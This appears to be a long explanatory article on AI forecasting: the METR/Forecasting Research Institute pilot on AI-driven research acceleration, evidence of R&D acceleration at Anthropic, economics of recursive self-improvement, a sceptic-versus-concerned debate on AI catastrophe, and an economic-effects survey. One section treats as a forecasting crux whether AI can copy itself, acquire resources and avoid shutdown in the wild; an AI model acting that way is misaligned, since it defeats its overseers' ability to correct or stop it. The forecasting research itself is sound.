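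In another post that month, Kapoor and Narayanan restated their view that AI will affect jobs slowly. The journalist Derek Thompson had agreed, citing average economic growth and unemployment below 5 per cent. But Kapoor and Narayanan expect misuse to follow a different path. A criminal can use a new capability without waiting for a company to reorganise its work, so attacks could change quickly, and a new AI system could create urgent dangers, even while most offices stay the same.

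Both groups expected the high scores and the ordinary economy of 2026, so these are not much help in choosing between the two views. In the joint essay, they said they were working together on measures that would distinguish their predicted futures early. Their separate work suggests what evidence each would look for. The AI Futures Project tracks how much AI speeds up AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise performance on real tasks and adoption by organisations.

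The clearest test may be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect it to lead to superintelligence, because better technical design cannot remove the obstacles outside the laboratory. But they say that if it happens, their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong.

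## AI that matches human researchers: a pilot study of what would follow

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a small pilot survey about what would happen if AI could do AI research as well as people. According to METR, the survey asked whether AI progress would then become at least three times as fast, and whether such a speed-up would have extreme effects on society, such as doubling the world's energy consumption within a year.

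A person can accept one of these steps and reject the other. The pilot had separate questions about each, so its results can show where forecasters disagree.

Eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting took part as experts, alongside ten superforecasters. They first gave their probabilities without any assumption, then gave them again assuming that AI systems had achieved various results in tests of research ability.

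### Effective compute and a threefold acceleration

Developers improve AI models by using more computing power, or compute, and by finding better algorithms. Effective compute combines the two in one number. Forecasters compare an older model with a newer one by estimating how much more compute a team would have needed to match the newer model with the older algorithms, given about three months to adapt to the larger scale. If the newer model used twice the compute, and its algorithms needed half as much compute for the same performance, effective compute grew fourfold.

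METR and the institute asked for the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. For example, if it grew tenfold a year in those six years, it grew a millionfold in all, and a threefold acceleration would fit that growth into two years. Effective compute would then grow a thousandfold a year, not thirtyfold, because there would be three tenfold steps each year instead of one. METR compares this to repeating the progress from before ChatGPT to GPT-5 every year.

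The deadline makes the condition for a "yes" harder to meet than it may look. The last two-year period that counts covers 2027 and 2028. If effective compute grew only tenfold in 2027, it would have to grow 100,000-fold in 2028, which is five times the old pace. So a forecaster who expects AI researchers to triple the speed of progress starting in mid-2028 could still answer "no".

It is also hard to say when two models built with different algorithms perform equally well. Earlier research usually compared how accurately models predict text, but that measure misses improvements from later stages of training, such as teaching a model to reason through a problem. The pilot instead relied on a hypothetical panel of experts who would use benchmarks and other investigations to judge the models' relative economic value. No such panel exists, so two forecasters could agree about every future model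 and still disagree about how the panel would rate it.

### What a research milestone would tell forecasters

The table gives the median forecasts that METR reports.

| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme societal events | Above 18% | Below 0.5% |

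When the two groups were asked to suppose that AI had succeeded on the month-long projects, the gap between their forecasts narrowed from 12 percentage points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters changed theirs. METR concludes that seeing whether AI can do such projects would resolve most of the groups' disagreement about acceleration.

The experts' forecasts barely change if AI succeeds, which is harder to interpret. They may already expect success, or they may think it makes little difference. An expert who gives acceleration a 20 per cent chance overall, 20.5 per cent if AI succeeds on the month-long projects and 5 per cent if it doesn't must be about 97 per cent sure that AI will succeed. If she has the same first two figures but is only 50 per cent sure of success, she must give acceleration a 19.5 per cent chance without it. A superforecaster whose three figures are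 8, 18 and 2 per cent would give success a chance of about 38 per cent.

A third possibility is that many experts changed their minds without changing the median. The median of eight answers, placed in order, is the midpoint between the fourth and the fifth. The other six experts could have changed their answers a lot without affecting it, as long as none of those answers crossed the middle.

Success on RE-Bench, whose tasks take people about a day, changed neither group's expectations much. Success meant a score of 1.4, close to the most that anyone could achieve in a week. *AI 2025 Forecasts*, by AI Digest, puts that maximum at about 1.5 to 1.8. One participant already thought such a score very likely. Another gave it at least an even chance but expected developers to train for the test, perhaps unintentionally, so the skill might not transfer. A third thought the benchmark missed novelty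 and open-ended planning, and cited Owen's interviews with AI researchers in *Automation of AI R&D* (2024). Those researchers considered engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas, but most still predicted that AI able to solve the engineering tests of the time would significantly accelerate AI research and development (R&D). They were more optimistic about such tests than the pilot's participants were.

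The two groups disagreed again under a stronger condition, in which a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. The experts in the pilot then thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. The near-agreement at about 20 per cent therefore applies only to the weaker milestone. Under full replacement, sceptics have to rely on obstacles other than a lack of research skill, such as a shortage of compute for experiments.

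### From faster AI to a different society

The four extreme events included world energy consumption doubling or halving within one year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. METR chose them as broad signs of explosive growth or severe instability because nobody could say in detail how society would change. The experts' median probability was above 18 per cent for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent.

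The superforecasters and the experts still disagreed when they supposed that AI progress had accelerated tenfold, so they must differ about more than whether it will accelerate. Both groups raised their probabilities by similar proportions, which left them far apart. If the acceleration doubled each group's probability for some event, for example, the superforecasters would go from 0.4 to 0.8 per cent and the experts from 20 to 40 per cent. Both would have treated the news as equally strong evidence, but the gap between them would have grown from about 20 percentage points to about 39.

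Some of the experts seem to have thought that upheaval could come without a threefold acceleration. They put the chance of such an acceleration at 20 per cent. If an event could happen only after the acceleration, an 18 per cent chance of the event would mean that it was 90 per cent likely to follow. This inference is uncertain because medians from separate questions need not fit together exactly.

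In their written explanations, the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and they expected AGI to change energy use massively. The superforecasters disagreed about whether the acceleration implied AGI. They also doubted that AGI would cause such a change in energy use or a disaster like COVID-19, because of technical and physical barriers and because people would intervene.

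The pilot could not fully separate these two disagreements. Experts who suppose the acceleration imagine machines that can do almost any job, while some superforecasters imagine better models and not much else. METR acknowledges signs that participants understood the terms differently. A follow-up could ask both groups to suppose that AGI exists, using a single definition of it. If the superforecasters' estimates then stayed below 1 per cent, the dispute would be about power stations, factories and governments rather than what faster AI progress means.

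The superforecasters have a strong case on energy. To double consumption in a year, the world would have to add about as much energy supply as it has now, along with the machines to use it. Even with excellent designs, builders would have to wait for steel, turbines and building sites. These barriers are less obviously relevant to a pandemic-scale disaster, which would not require construction on that scale.

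The events are so extreme that a superforecaster could consider them very unlikely without expecting an ordinary world. Someone could expect AI to replace a third of office workers by 2030 and still think that energy consumption has almost no chance of doubling in any one year. The pilot therefore shows a disagreement about the most extreme outcomes but does not explore the wide range of outcomes between those and an ordinary world.

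### How much weight the pilot can bear

METR describes the results as only suggestive. One of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science, one had a master's degree in a field relevant to AI, and three more had done machine-learning research. All had some experience forecasting AI trends, and people who choose that work may take rapid acceleration more seriously than most AI researchers do. On several questions, participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude, so adding or removing one or two people could have changed the median greatly.

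Neither group has forecast AI progress well enough to be a clear authority. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, Forecasting Research Institute's analysis of an earlier tournament, again shows that superforecasters did poorly on AI, but the subject experts' forecasts were also too low. Experts have continued to make this mistake. In the LEAP survey of November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. One reader objected that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved only five.

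That record is a reason to raise the superforecasters' 8 per cent for acceleration, because that forecast is about AI. It has much less bearing on their forecasts for energy and disasters, since people who are too cautious about AI test scores may still be right about how long it takes to build a power grid.

### Has AI become a researcher?

By late 2026, AI systems had taken over part of AI research but had not clearly met the pilot's condition of beating people on open-ended, month-long projects. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI claimed to have an automated research intern, meaning a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still decide what to research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) gives March 2028 as OpenAI's target for a full AI researcher.

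Anthropic measures the change with an R&D Automation Index, which covers much more than the share of code that AI writes. In September the company said that its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI R&D work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Benjamin Todd extrapolated the company's data and projected that Claude would lead its research by mid-2027 and might be near full automation by the end of that year. Six months is a short period from which to project another year of growth, particularly if AI took over the easiest work first.

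AI looked less capable in an independent test. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents unpublished research questions and had the original authors judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the papers they produced. Two cases are too few to show how often AI would fail, but the failures were in open-ended research and not in engineering, as the pilot's third participant expected.

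### Has AI research sped up?

Progress can accelerate long before AI replaces researchers, because people work faster with AI assistance. In May 2026 METR criticised Anthropic for overlooking this. Anthropic's February risk report had concluded that the risks from automated R&D were low, but METR thought the evidence was inadequate, partly because it relied on a small staff survey.

Surveys of this kind are hard to interpret. In METR's survey of technical workers, respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI helped them. By autumn, according to The Indian Express, Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model were reporting in informal polls and interviews that they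 were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

Even if the employees are right, bottlenecks could keep the gain in AI progress far below twelvefold. If AI makes 55 per cent of the research process twelve times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole process goes about twice as fast. METR has piloted an experiment, described in its research notes, to measure the benefit without relying on people's impressions. It randomly assigned each participant one of two Claude models and gave them all eight working hours to make the same piece of software run faster.

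METR also spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic from the inside, examining scores for unreleased models and interviewing about 15 staff. Its researchers concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Mowshowitz quotes their main statistical result, that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). The index combines many benchmarks.

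The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change, and they thought AI was probably responsible for most of it. This is a much stronger claim than Anthropic's own in September, when the company had found no sustained twofold acceleration and, according to Mowshowitz, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Unreleased models explain part of the difference. The public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the usual rate, but the unreleased models make that less plausible.

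Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it was open to several interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other companies go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was contributing.

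The result matters for Anthropic's safety rules. Its policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is met when progress is at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research and AI is a plausible cause. In a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026) argues that it already has, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), her colleagues call it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its early warning threshold by mid-July, though they agree that the models at that time posed little risk of catastrophe.

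A doubling would still fall short of the pilot's threefold acceleration. Two years at twice the old rate would bring four years' worth of progress, not the six required. If 2027 went at twice the old rate, 2028 would have to go at four times the old rate. The comparison is loose, because METR studied one company, measured benchmark scores rather than effective compute, and used a later baseline period than the pilot. If effective compute was already growing faster in 2024 and 2025 than it had since 2018, Anthropic is closer to the pilot's threshold than a factor of two suggests.

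### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when the feedback loop behind recursive self-improvement would be strong enough to keep accelerating progress without any additional researchers or compute. They use elasticities, which give the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. In their baseline model, progress keeps accelerating if:

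a + (b × c) > 1

Here a is the effect of existing algorithms on the discovery of further improvements, apart from any help from AI. It is below 1 if good ideas become harder to find. b is the effect of better algorithms on AI's capabilities, and c is the effect of those capabilities on the discovery of improvements. Suppose a is 0.4, b is 0.5 and c is 0.8. The total, a + bc, is then 0.8, so progress would gradually slow if nobody added people or compute. If AI became more useful in research and c rose to 1.4, the total would be 1.1 and progress would keep accelerating.

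Full automation does not guarantee a total above 1. The difficulty of finding new ideas might grow faster than AI's ability to find them. Other inputs could also hold research back, including compute for experiments, high-quality data and, while people are still needed, human judgement about which ideas are worth trying. As an input becomes scarce, c falls, so an acceleration could start and then fade.

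Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for the acceleration in AI progress to be self-sustaining, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI R&D about 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain per point since coding agents appeared has been 9 per cent. Over ten points, research productivity would grow about 4-fold at the required rate and about 2.4-fold at the estimated rate. They conclude that the acceleration was probably not yet self-sustaining, but that the feedback had been getting stronger.

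This is compatible with METR's later finding that progress at Anthropic had doubled. Progress can speed up while companies add compute and AI becomes more useful, even if it would slow down again without them. But the 9 per cent depends on engineers' reports of their own productivity, which are weak evidence of how far the loop is from the threshold. METR found no significant bottleneck likely to stop further progress within twelve months, but its researchers had changed their minds about bottlenecks several times during the investigation and were not confident in that assessment.

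Cunningham and colleagues also explain how AI progress could accelerate without producing the AGI that the pilot's experts had in mind. They distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising algorithms for AI research, from the broad ones that other industries need. A feedback loop might improve the narrow capabilities quickly because a computer can test the results, while AI's ability to manage a building site or treat a patient improves much more slowly. METR's estimate of a doubling covers only well-specified tasks, so it does not rule out such uneven progress.

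By November 2026, there was some early evidence for the superforecasters' other reason for doubt, human intervention. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the whole industry to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. METR's researchers were still examining Anthropic when Amodei made his appeal, and they found the company moving at about twice its former speed.

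## Powerful AI this century: a structured debate between sceptics and the concerned

In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They also gave forecasts for "powerful AI", which the institute defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant domains. This is a more ambitious milestone than those in METR's 2025 pilot. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the following median forecasts.

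| By 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI exists | 90% | 88% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years | 1% | 32% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe (forecast at the start) | 0.10% | 25% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe (forecast at the end) | 0.12% | 20% |

An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below one million or world output stayed below $1 trillion a year.

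Almost none of the disagreement about catastrophe comes from different forecasts of whether powerful AI will arrive this century. If only powerful AI could cause the catastrophe, dividing each group's final median for catastrophe by its final median for powerful AI gives the risk once powerful AI exists. That risk is about 0.13 per cent for the sceptics (0.12 ÷ 0.90) and 23 per cent for the concerned (20 ÷ 0.88). A sceptic who adopted the concerned group's 88 per cent forecast for powerful AI would still put the overall risk of catastrophe at about 0.12 per cent.

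### How the debate worked

The institute used an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. It recruited the 11 sceptics from its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, choosing people who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 per cent and explained their reasoning well. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts in particular fields. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. The institute expected them to put the risk above 10 per cent, and found many of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Because the institute selected people for their disagreement, the gap between the groups is weak evidence of how divided forecasters are in general.

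Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups debated in an online forum, and every two weeks each person had a call with someone from the other group. On these calls they summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their forecasts.

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six attributed the change to how policymakers and the public had responded to AI risk, so the news may have influenced them more than the debate did.

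Each group could list most of the other's best arguments, so misunderstanding does not seem to be the main cause of the gap. But a reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's first argument, that humanity survives only if many things go right.

### What a crux is worth

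The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The institute turned the most promising into 33 questions that participants spent about ten minutes each on, and four that they spent about an hour on. All but one had a deadline around 2030.

A useful crux must have a real chance of going either way, and the answer must make a large difference. Rosenberg and colleagues combined these two conditions in a measure called value of information, which is how much a person can expect the answer to change their forecast. A second measure, value of discrimination, is how much two people can expect the answer to reduce their disagreement. Both use a logarithmic scale, on which a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent counts for more than a rise from 15 to 18 per cent.

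The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown "in the wild". The report works through this question for a sceptic and a concerned participant, pseudonymously called Blake and Yael.

| | Blake's risk of catastrophe | Yael's risk of catastrophe | Gap in percentage points |
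|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave the finding a 15 per cent chance and Yael gave it 31.5 per cent. The report combines these by converting them to odds and taking the geometric mean, which gives 22.2 per cent. The expected gap is then:

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points

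So the answer should narrow the gap by about one point. The report gives the reduction as 1.2 points, or 5.35 per cent, apparently because it applies a percentage from the logarithmic scale to the original gap.

Even this small reduction depends on whose probability one uses. With Yael's own 31.5 per cent, the expected gap would still be 22.7 points, because nobody can coherently expect new evidence to make them less worried on average. The expected gap shrinks only because the calculation gives weight to Blake's view that METR probably won't find these abilities. If METR did find them, Blake and Yael would disagree more than before.

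The sceptics' low starting estimates also limit how likely any near-term crux is to raise their forecasts substantially. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent cannot consistently see more than a 10 per cent chance of learning something that would raise that estimate to 1 per cent. Several cruxes together might have a larger effect, but the institute did not ask how participants would react to combinations of events. In *Conditional Trees*, a related project, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues also measured value of information, and drew 75 questions from interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters.

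### Which near-term questions mattered

The METR question, in its short or long version, was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant. The table gives each group's median forecasts for this and some other questions. Not everyone answered every question, so small differences from the starting forecasts of 0.1 and 25 per cent mean little.

| Event by about 2030 | Its probability: sceptics | Its probability: concerned | Risk of catastrophe if it happens: sceptics | Risk of catastrophe if it happens: concerned |
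|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR finds the three abilities | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1% | 28% |
| Three of five named AI alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 3% | 20% | 0.1% | 6% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2% | 11.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
| The US government requires AI testing before deployment | 10% | 80% | 0.1% | 21% |
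| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 10% | 25% | 0.1% | 25% |

For each group, the most informative of these near-term questions was whether people like themselves would change their minds. A change of mind among alignment researchers, who study how to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend, would greatly influence the concerned group but have almost no effect on the sceptics. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question said it would make no difference to them. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people may follow their peers because a change of mind by someone whose reasoning they trust would signal surprising new information.

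Questions about US economic growth and testing rules had no value as cruxes for the median person in either group, and questions about AI's skill at coding and solving new mathematical problems had very little. Participants could therefore learn a lot about AI's progress by 2030 without agreeing much more about the risk.

### Why the gap remained

The two groups disagreed partly because they expected change to happen at different speeds once powerful AI exists. When asked when AI would replace humans as the main force that determines the future, the concerned group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450, although three sceptics said "never". The sceptics expected that many important tasks would still need people, that robotics would progress slowly and that adoption would be slow. They gave a 20.4 per cent chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely deployed, for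 instance because of its cost or a collective decision not to deploy it. The concerned group put the chance at 4 per cent.

Agreement about 2100 may also hide disagreement about earlier dates. In the 2022 tournament, according to Hadshar, the median superforecaster gave a 21 per cent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI existed, compared with 46 per cent among experts. The figures for 2100 were much closer, at 75 and 85 per cent. The arrival date matters to forecasts of catastrophe by 2100, because powerful AI that arrived in 2090 would have only ten years to cause one.

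The groups also disagreed about how well institutions would respond. Sceptics thought that warning signs would appear early and that people would add safeguards, as they had with other dangerous technologies. Concerned participants argued that competition would push companies and governments to take risks. Yet only the concerned group thought the United States would probably require testing by 2030. They must have doubted that such rules would be enough, while the sceptics felt fairly safe without expecting them by then.

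A deeper disagreement was over the burden of proof. Sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and thought extinction would require many unlikely steps. The concerned started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones, and thought survival would require many successes. These starting points can produce very different probabilities. If a catastrophe requires five independent failures, each with a 30 per cent chance, its probability is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 per cent. If avoiding it requires five independent successes, each with a 95 per cent chance, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent.

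The concerned group also put more trust than the sceptics in theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of the institute's summary thought this might follow from their position, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen. Another agreed but said this did not make the arguments more reliable, and saw their failure to persuade people with good forecasting records as a strong warning. But those records mostly cover events within a couple of years, so they are weaker evidence about who is right about 2100.

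The groups' forecasts were much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms: extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10.

| When AI causes at least one of these | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100–2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200–3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

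These are medians, so they don't add up exactly. The concerned group placed most of the risk in this century, when powerful AI would be new, while the sceptics placed most of it later. So the sceptics did not think powerful AI was safe, and several called even a 1 per cent risk of extinction alarmingly high.

### When the milestone is economic growth

The one long-term crux was whether world output would grow by more than 15 per cent in any year by 2070. At that rate output would double in about five years. The median concerned participant gave a year of such growth a 43 per cent chance, and the median sceptic 2 per cent. The highest sceptic forecast, 11.2 per cent, was below the lowest concerned forecast, 15 per cent. The two groups gave powerful AI almost the same probability but had very different expectations for the economy.

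They also disagreed about whether such growth would be a good sign. Ten participants would raise their forecast of catastrophe, eight would lower it and four would leave it unchanged, and both the sceptics and the concerned were split. Growth that fast would suggest that AI was extremely powerful, but also that people could control it well enough to use it. Unlike a benchmark score, a growth milestone requires widespread deployment and a functioning economy, so it is evidence about society as well as AI.

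The 2022 tournament had included the same growth threshold, with a deadline of 2100. Its 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters, spent four months forecasting threats to humanity and had incentives to write persuasive explanations. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that neither side materially changed the other's views. Participants later answered a survey question about AGI, defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or have equally profound effects. Another question defined transformative AI as any scenario in which annual world output exceeds 115 per cent of its previous peak. Hadshar gives the medians.

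| | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 25% | 20% |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | 3.8% | 16% | 15% |
| Growth above 15% in a year by 2100 | 3% | 10% | 5% |

If growth that fast required AGI, the superforecasters' medians would imply a 29 per cent chance of such growth by 2070, given AGI by then (3.8 ÷ 13), and the experts' medians would imply a 64 per cent chance (16 ÷ 25). The experts' probability of AGI was about twice the superforecasters', and their implied probability of fast growth given AGI would also be about twice as high. Disagreement about whether AGI will arrive and about whether it would lead to fast growth would then contribute about equally to the fourfold difference in their forecasts of transformative AI.

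The last two rows are inconsistent, however. They describe the same growth, but every group gave it a lower probability by the later deadline, which allows thirty more years. As in the AI Impacts surveys, the wording may be the cause. The phrase "transformative AI" may have made people think about what AI could do, while the plain growth question may have made them think about economic history.

The institute could not score forecasts for 2100, so it also asked participants to predict one another's answers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the superforecasters who did this best put the risk of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for those who did it worst. Among experts the figures were 1.1 and 32 per cent. This is weak evidence that the lower forecasts are right. The best predictors may have understood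 the opposing arguments better, but people who assume that others think as they do will also predict a group well if their own views are near its middle.

### What has happened since 2023

Most of the cruxes cannot be fully scored until 2030. One sceptic pointed out that an AI system could have all three abilities in only a very weak form, so even a "yes" on the METR question might not settle much. Another crux that would bring the groups closer was whether the computing power needed for top performance on a major benchmark would fall a hundredfold within one month. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, a much smaller acceleration.

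AI has since matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, and OpenAI has credited a model with solving a well-known mathematical problem. The participants' answers suggest that these results would do little to reduce the disagreement between the sceptics and the concerned, whether or not the results meet the exact terms of the institute's questions on forecasting and mathematics.

The tournament's superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and its experts expected it in 2030, but it happened in 2025. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, an unofficial summary, a follow-up in September 2025 found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7 per cent probability to benchmark results that later occurred.

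After these errors, sceptics who thought dangerous AI would not arrive by 2100 should be more worried. But an AI winning an Olympiad medal is little evidence against the view that killing every human would be extremely difficult, even for a very capable AI.

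## Rapid AI progress by 2030: what economists, AI experts and superforecasters expect to follow

A survey can separate disagreement about AI from disagreement about its economic effects by asking each person how likely rapid AI progress is, and then what growth and employment they would expect if it happened. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) put these questions about the United States to 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 policy researchers), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete on average.

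The four groups gave similar forecasts of AI's capabilities in 2030, and all expected economic growth to stay near its recent rate. Their growth forecasts varied more when they assumed rapid AI progress, especially within each group. Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree much more about AI's economic effects than about the pace of AI progress. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite in a 2025 blog post.

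### Three scenarios for 2030

Karger and colleagues described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030. The table gives some of the details.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student but rarely solves hard problems | Quickly improves solar cells or fusion components, with human assistants | Shortens years of research to months, weeks or days |
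| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take an experienced person eight hours | Almost all of those that take up to five days | No human freelancer can do better |
| Novels | Need heavy rewriting by a person | Publishable after normal editing | Good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slower than most people | Do so in any American home, as fast as most people | Wash up in any home in the world and fix the plumbing, faster than most people |

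A capability counts only if it is about as reliable as a human professional and its computing cost is no higher than the 2025 salary of a suitable professional for the same amount of time. This cost limit is much stricter than LEAP's limit for AGI, so anyone who expects small economic effects must be thinking of obstacles other than price. The instructions listed some, including regulation, social norms and the time it takes to fit new technology into existing work.

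Respondents imagined a panel of experts at the end of 2030 and gave the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice. The table shows each group's average.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| Public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

LEAP asked a similar question in 2025, but about the percentage of panel members who would choose each scenario. Those answers are not probabilities. Someone sure that most experts will choose "moderate" could still expect a quarter of them to choose "rapid", and would then answer 25 per cent for "rapid" in LEAP's version and close to zero in the newer one. The newer answers are therefore closer to real probabilities, although they still concern a panel's opinion of AI.

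Both versions also fit every possible future into three categories, so someone who expects AI in 2030 to be no better than in 2025 has to choose "slow", and someone who expects superintelligence has to choose "rapid". Parts of the slow scenario may already be out of date. It describes AI that rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, but in July 2026 OpenAI credited a model with solving a well-known open problem in mathematics.

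### What rapid progress would change

Respondents forecast each economic outcome first without any assumption about AI, then under each scenario. The table gives median forecasts. Labour force participation, the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6 per cent at the start of 2025. The richest tenth of households owned 71.2 per cent of the country's wealth in 2023.

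| Outcome | Assumption | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth, 2025–2029 | None | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| | Rapid progress | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Annual growth, 2045–2049 | None | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| | Rapid progress | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | None | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
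| | Rapid progress | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |
| Wealth of the richest tenth, 2050 | None | 75.0% | 75.0% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| | Rapid progress | 80.0% | 80.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

Without any assumption about AI, the economists expected growth of about 2.5 per cent in the late 2020s, while eight of nine official and private forecasts put it at about 2 per cent. On the economists' figures, rapid progress would add one more point by the late 2040s and make the American economy 25 per cent larger in 2050 than in their forecast with no assumption about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, notes that the last ten-year period with growth above 3.5 per cent was 1992 to 2001. So economists who suppose that AI can outperform the best human workers expect growth like that of the 1990s, while some economic models of full automation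 predict around 30 per cent a year.

Economists gave similar forecasts for total factor productivity, a measure of technical progress defined as output per unit of combined labour and capital. It was growing by about 1 per cent a year in 2025. They expected it to grow by 1.5 per cent a year in the late 2040s, or 2.5 per cent with rapid AI progress.

The fall in labour force participation is more unusual, since the annual rate was last below 60 per cent in the 1960s, when far fewer women had jobs. Some of the fall would happen anyway as the population ages. Karger and colleagues estimate AI's part by comparing scenarios. The rate was 62 per cent in February 2026, and it would fall by 7 percentage points with rapid AI progress and by 2.8 points with slow progress. The difference of 4.2 points is about 11 million people, which they round to 10 million. They warn that AI might not cause the whole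 difference, because the two scenarios would probably differ in other ways too.

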